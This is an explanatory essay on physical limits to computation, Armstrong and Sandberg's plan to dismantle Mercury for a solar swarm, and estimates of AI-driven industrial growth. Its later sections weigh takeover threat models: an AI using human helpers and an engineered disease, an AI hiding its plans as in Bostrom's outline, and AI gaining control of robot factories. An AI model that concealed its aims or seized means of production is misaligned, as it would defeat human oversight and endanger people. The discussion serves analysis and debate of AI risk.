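Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run, because a system's energy determines how fast it can change. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann used this to estimate that no computer could process more than about mc²/h bits a second, where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied a later theorem to a computer of one kilogram and one litre. The theorem says that a system with energy E needs at least a time h/4E to reach a state clearly different from its present one. The computer can therefore perform at most 4mc²/h operations a second, which *Molecular Electronics* gives as about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰.

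A machine made of atoms could not approach these limits, because a computer operating at them would have to turn its whole mass into energy and would be a ball of radiation and particles hotter than the centre of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* considers a more realistic computer that stores its bits in atomic nuclei, and puts its limit at about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2025 performs about 10¹⁶ simple operations a second and, with its heat sink, weighs a kilogram or more.

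Heat would stop an ordinary computer long before it reached 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit would require at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. With about a kilowatt, the power of one AI chip, the same limit allows about 3.5 × 10²³ erasures a second, or 35 million for every operation the chip performs now. Reversible computers could produce less heat per operation because they avoid erasing bits. Four years after *Nanosystems*, Drexler and Merkle calculated that one such design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation than the book had estimated.

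Even the most powerful computer could not find the best protein with 100 amino acids by checking each possibility in turn, so it would need a better search method. There are about 10¹³⁰ such proteins, and Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that the whole universe has performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly 20 trillion times what humanity uses. The part that reaches the Earth is almost 9,000 times human use. Matter is also plentiful. Mercury, the smallest planet, has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, and people would need more than three billion years to extract that much material from the Earth at the current rate.

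The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large machine can work together. Light travels about 6 centimetres during one cycle of a fast present-day processor. If computers surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance, a signal would take more than six minutes to cross from one side to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, a six-minute delay is like a person waiting six weeks for a message to arrive, so such a machine would probably work more like a society of separate minds than a single one.

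### From Mercury to other galaxies

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works through a construction project on this scale. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, because easy travel would make it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. They used exploratory engineering and added the assumptions that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and that they can automate any task they can perform.

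The energy would come from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, built with material from Mercury. Work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power launches material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material becomes mirrors and other collecting equipment, which takes five years, and the new equipment sends more power back to Mercury. On these figures, the first square kilometre would lift enough material in five years for about 670 square kilometres of mirror. About six such rounds would produce enough mirrors to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's full calculation gives 31 years, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four.

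Changing the details makes little difference. If each round produced only a tenth as much, the project would take about nine rounds instead of six. The project doesn't need exotic materials either, since the mirrors could be mostly iron. In the talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called taking planets apart the conservative assumption. It would be more daring to assume super-strong materials that made this unnecessary.

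But the calculation covers only energy and mirrors, not the machines that dig, smelt and launch. To keep pace, those machines would have to double in number about every six months, so they would have to build copies of themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg cite two self-copying designs from 1980: a NASA factory for the Moon and a probe by Freitas. The probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel slowly.

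The finished swarm would power electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. In the version that uses the most energy, each probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it a fusion rocket for slowing down on arrival. The probes leave at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Two go to each of about 760 million galaxies, in case one hits a speck of dust. Launching them all would use the swarm's entire output for six hours, which gives the paper its title.

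Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this size partly by comparing it to the smallest acorns, which weigh about a gram and can grow into trees. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, as in Freitas's design, the same launch would use 11,400 years of the swarm's power.

| Step | Main figure | Does it assume self-copying machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn Mercury into a swarm of mirrors | 31 years | Yes, because the mining and launching equipment has to multiply |
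| Launch the probes | 6 hours of power | No, once the swarm, guns and probes exist |
| Travel between galaxies | 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light | No |
| Slow down on arrival | Fission, fusion or antimatter rocket | No |
| Build a new swarm and more probes | 30-gram payload | Yes, because the payload has to make everything else |

Only the tiny payload requires anything like molecular manufacturing. Seeds are self-copying builders that small, but none can build a mirror factory on an asteroid. The speed of light also limits how far the project could spread. Even probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach only about 4 billion galaxies, or 2 per cent of the bright ones in the observable universe, because the expansion of space carries the others away too fast.

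Bostrom calls the state of being near ceilings like these "technological maturity". In a 2013 paper, he defined it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. The definition doesn't require any particular machine, so if diamondoid factories are impossible, a mature civilisation would use the best alternative that physics allows.

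The definition doesn't include a date either. Bostrom conjectures that a civilisation that never stops doing research will eventually gain every important capability, but that could take ten years or ten million. Someone can therefore accept that a superintelligence would lead to technological maturity and still doubt that it would have a nanofactory within a year.

Few people have tried to work out such dates. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, such as estimating how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if many human-level AI systems worked on it a hundred times faster than people. Epoch AI could think of only one person doing this kind of work publicly, the physicist Damon Binder, but he studies solar power and robots.

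### Robots that build robots

Even if molecular manufacturing is impossible or decades away, AI systems could direct people and ordinary machines. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might speed up production. AI systems would first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, in factories that make more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with present physical technology and AI that can do all mental work, this machinery could copy itself about once a year. Nanotechnology is the last stage in their sequence.

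In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reached a similar figure from US government statistics. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The statistics are tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Binder replaced the human labour in these tables with robots and computer chips, then used a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow.

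Binder calculated that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time, with no new technology apart from the AI and its robots. The present economy can't grow this fast because new factories need new workers, who can't be manufactured as robots can. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

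One doubling a year is a top speed, and an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years because robots and the tools for making them are scarce. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, he identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

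Critics doubt that the materials would last. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of economic output, so even large increases in its cost would do little harm, and that only oil would truly run short. One reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the output of the entire economy. That would be a real problem for electronics manufacturers, though they have already replaced some of the gold in chips with copper.

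The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises earlier forecasts for relying on a model in which output rises in proportion to capital. Binder avoids that model's theory of where new ideas come from, but he too assumes that the thousandth factory produces as much as the first. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* points out that electric motors are already about 90 per cent efficient, so they can hardly improve. This is a fair reason to doubt that better machines would make growth much faster, but Binder doesn't assume better machines.

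Some readers of *The industrial explosion* thought its estimates were too cautious. One asked in the comments why the reproduction rates of living things should limit the speed of machines, when evolution may not have found the fastest design. Another passed on the objection that the study assumes workers' abilities follow a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output much more than the study's estimate.

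An economy also might not do everything it could. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

Present robot production gives a rough comparison. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and were doubling production every six months. They also made about 570,000 robotic arms, but were doubling production of those only every eight years. In the most comparable historical cases, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, sudden demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. Epoch AI calculates that a similar shock could make production of established types of robot double every 10 to 16 months, even with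 human managers and workers. But a small industry can grow by taking metal, power and staff from other industries, which a whole economy can't do.

Going from 16,000 robots to about 8 billion, or one for every person, takes 19 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at different doubling times. The one-week doubling time comes from Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which discusses the case for doubling times that short and the limits that natural resources might set.

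| Time per doubling | Where the figure comes from | Time for 19 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Growth in the production of robotic arms in 2025 | 152 years |
| 1 year | Estimates for robot factories | 19 years |
| 1 week | Later discussion of much faster growth | About 4 months |
| 1 hour | Drexler's desktop factory | 19 hours |

At one doubling a year, Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of solar panels would take about 55 years to become a full swarm, instead of 31. On these assumptions, ordinary robots could do the work of nanotechnology at the largest scale within a human lifetime, though not within a week.

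### Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares use nanotechnology to illustrate how far human technology is from its limits. They write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology allowed the AI to win immediately. In the book's story, the AI relies on human helpers and an engineered disease.

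Their supporters have made similar replies. A commenter in *For FAI*, an older forum discussion, said that nanotechnology was one of a dozen powerful technologies an AI might use, so at least one would probably work. If ten technologies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65 per cent. But they share some obstacles, such as slow experiments, that could delay all ten. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that large self-copying machines would have much the same practical consequences as Drexler's, because an AI with them could do without human industry.

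These are good replies to anyone who thinks that a flaw in *Nanosystems* would make a hostile superintelligence harmless, since a pandemic doesn't require diamond gears. But they don't show that humanity would lose quickly, or that it would certainly lose. According to a Lawfare article on the book, Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

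*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a post on the website of the AI company Mechanize, argues against the claim that people will have only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so.

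Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp change. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. In their view, AI systems would spend time in a similar position, and people could find and correct the systems' faults, as they have with successive language models.

Nanotechnology, which Barnett and colleagues don't mention, affects how sharp the change would be. Machines that doubled in number every hour could take an AI from dependence on people to overwhelming power within days. If its machines doubled once a year, it would need people to supply chips, electricity and repairs for much longer. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that some pessimistic assumptions depend on an AI quickly finding ways to replace people. Its author expects that developing self-copying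 nanobots would require physical research with the help of leading human laboratories.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow progress would not help much. They compare AI systems to dragons that people try to enslave. The dragons will burn their keepers once they are fully grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows whether slower growth would make dragons safer, because dragons do not exist. The analogy assumes that the keepers learn nothing useful while the dragons are small.

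But extra time helps only if the AI reveals its faults before that time runs out, and the AI in Bostrom's takeover outline hides its plans. It also might not need to build anything in secret. If robot factories are as profitable as Binder expects, companies and governments will build them openly and may put AI systems in charge. An AI could then gain control of its own means of production without inventing nanotechnology.

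### What kind of limit matters

The claim that physical limits restrict a superintelligence can mean that some things can never exist, that a given supply of energy and matter can produce only a limited amount, or that nobody can make certain things by a given date.

The laws of physics rule out faster-than-light probes and materials far stronger than graphene, however advanced the technology, so it is not literally true that a superintelligence could build anything. These limits matter to claims about the distant future, such as how many galaxies a civilisation could reach or what technological maturity would include. They hardly affect the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous, because a machine or disease could kill people without approaching these limits.

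Limits on resources matter to claims that an AI could build up its power in secret or outproduce a large country from a small base. Suppose an AI had 100 megawatts of power, as a large data centre might, and a perfect molecular factory that used 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's figure for irreversible manufacturing. It could make a kilogram of product a second, or 86 tonnes a day. That is enough for 86 million one-gram drones, but only about a sixty-thousandth of the world's daily steel output. To make much more, the AI would have to build or seize other power stations, or develop a more efficient process.

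Limits on dates affect claims about how much warning people would have and how much a lead would be worth. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a lead of only months in nanotechnology could destroy all its competitors. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A six-month head start would mean only 41 per cent more. If production doubled every week, it would in theory mean 67 million times as much, though the leader would probably run short of energy or materials first.
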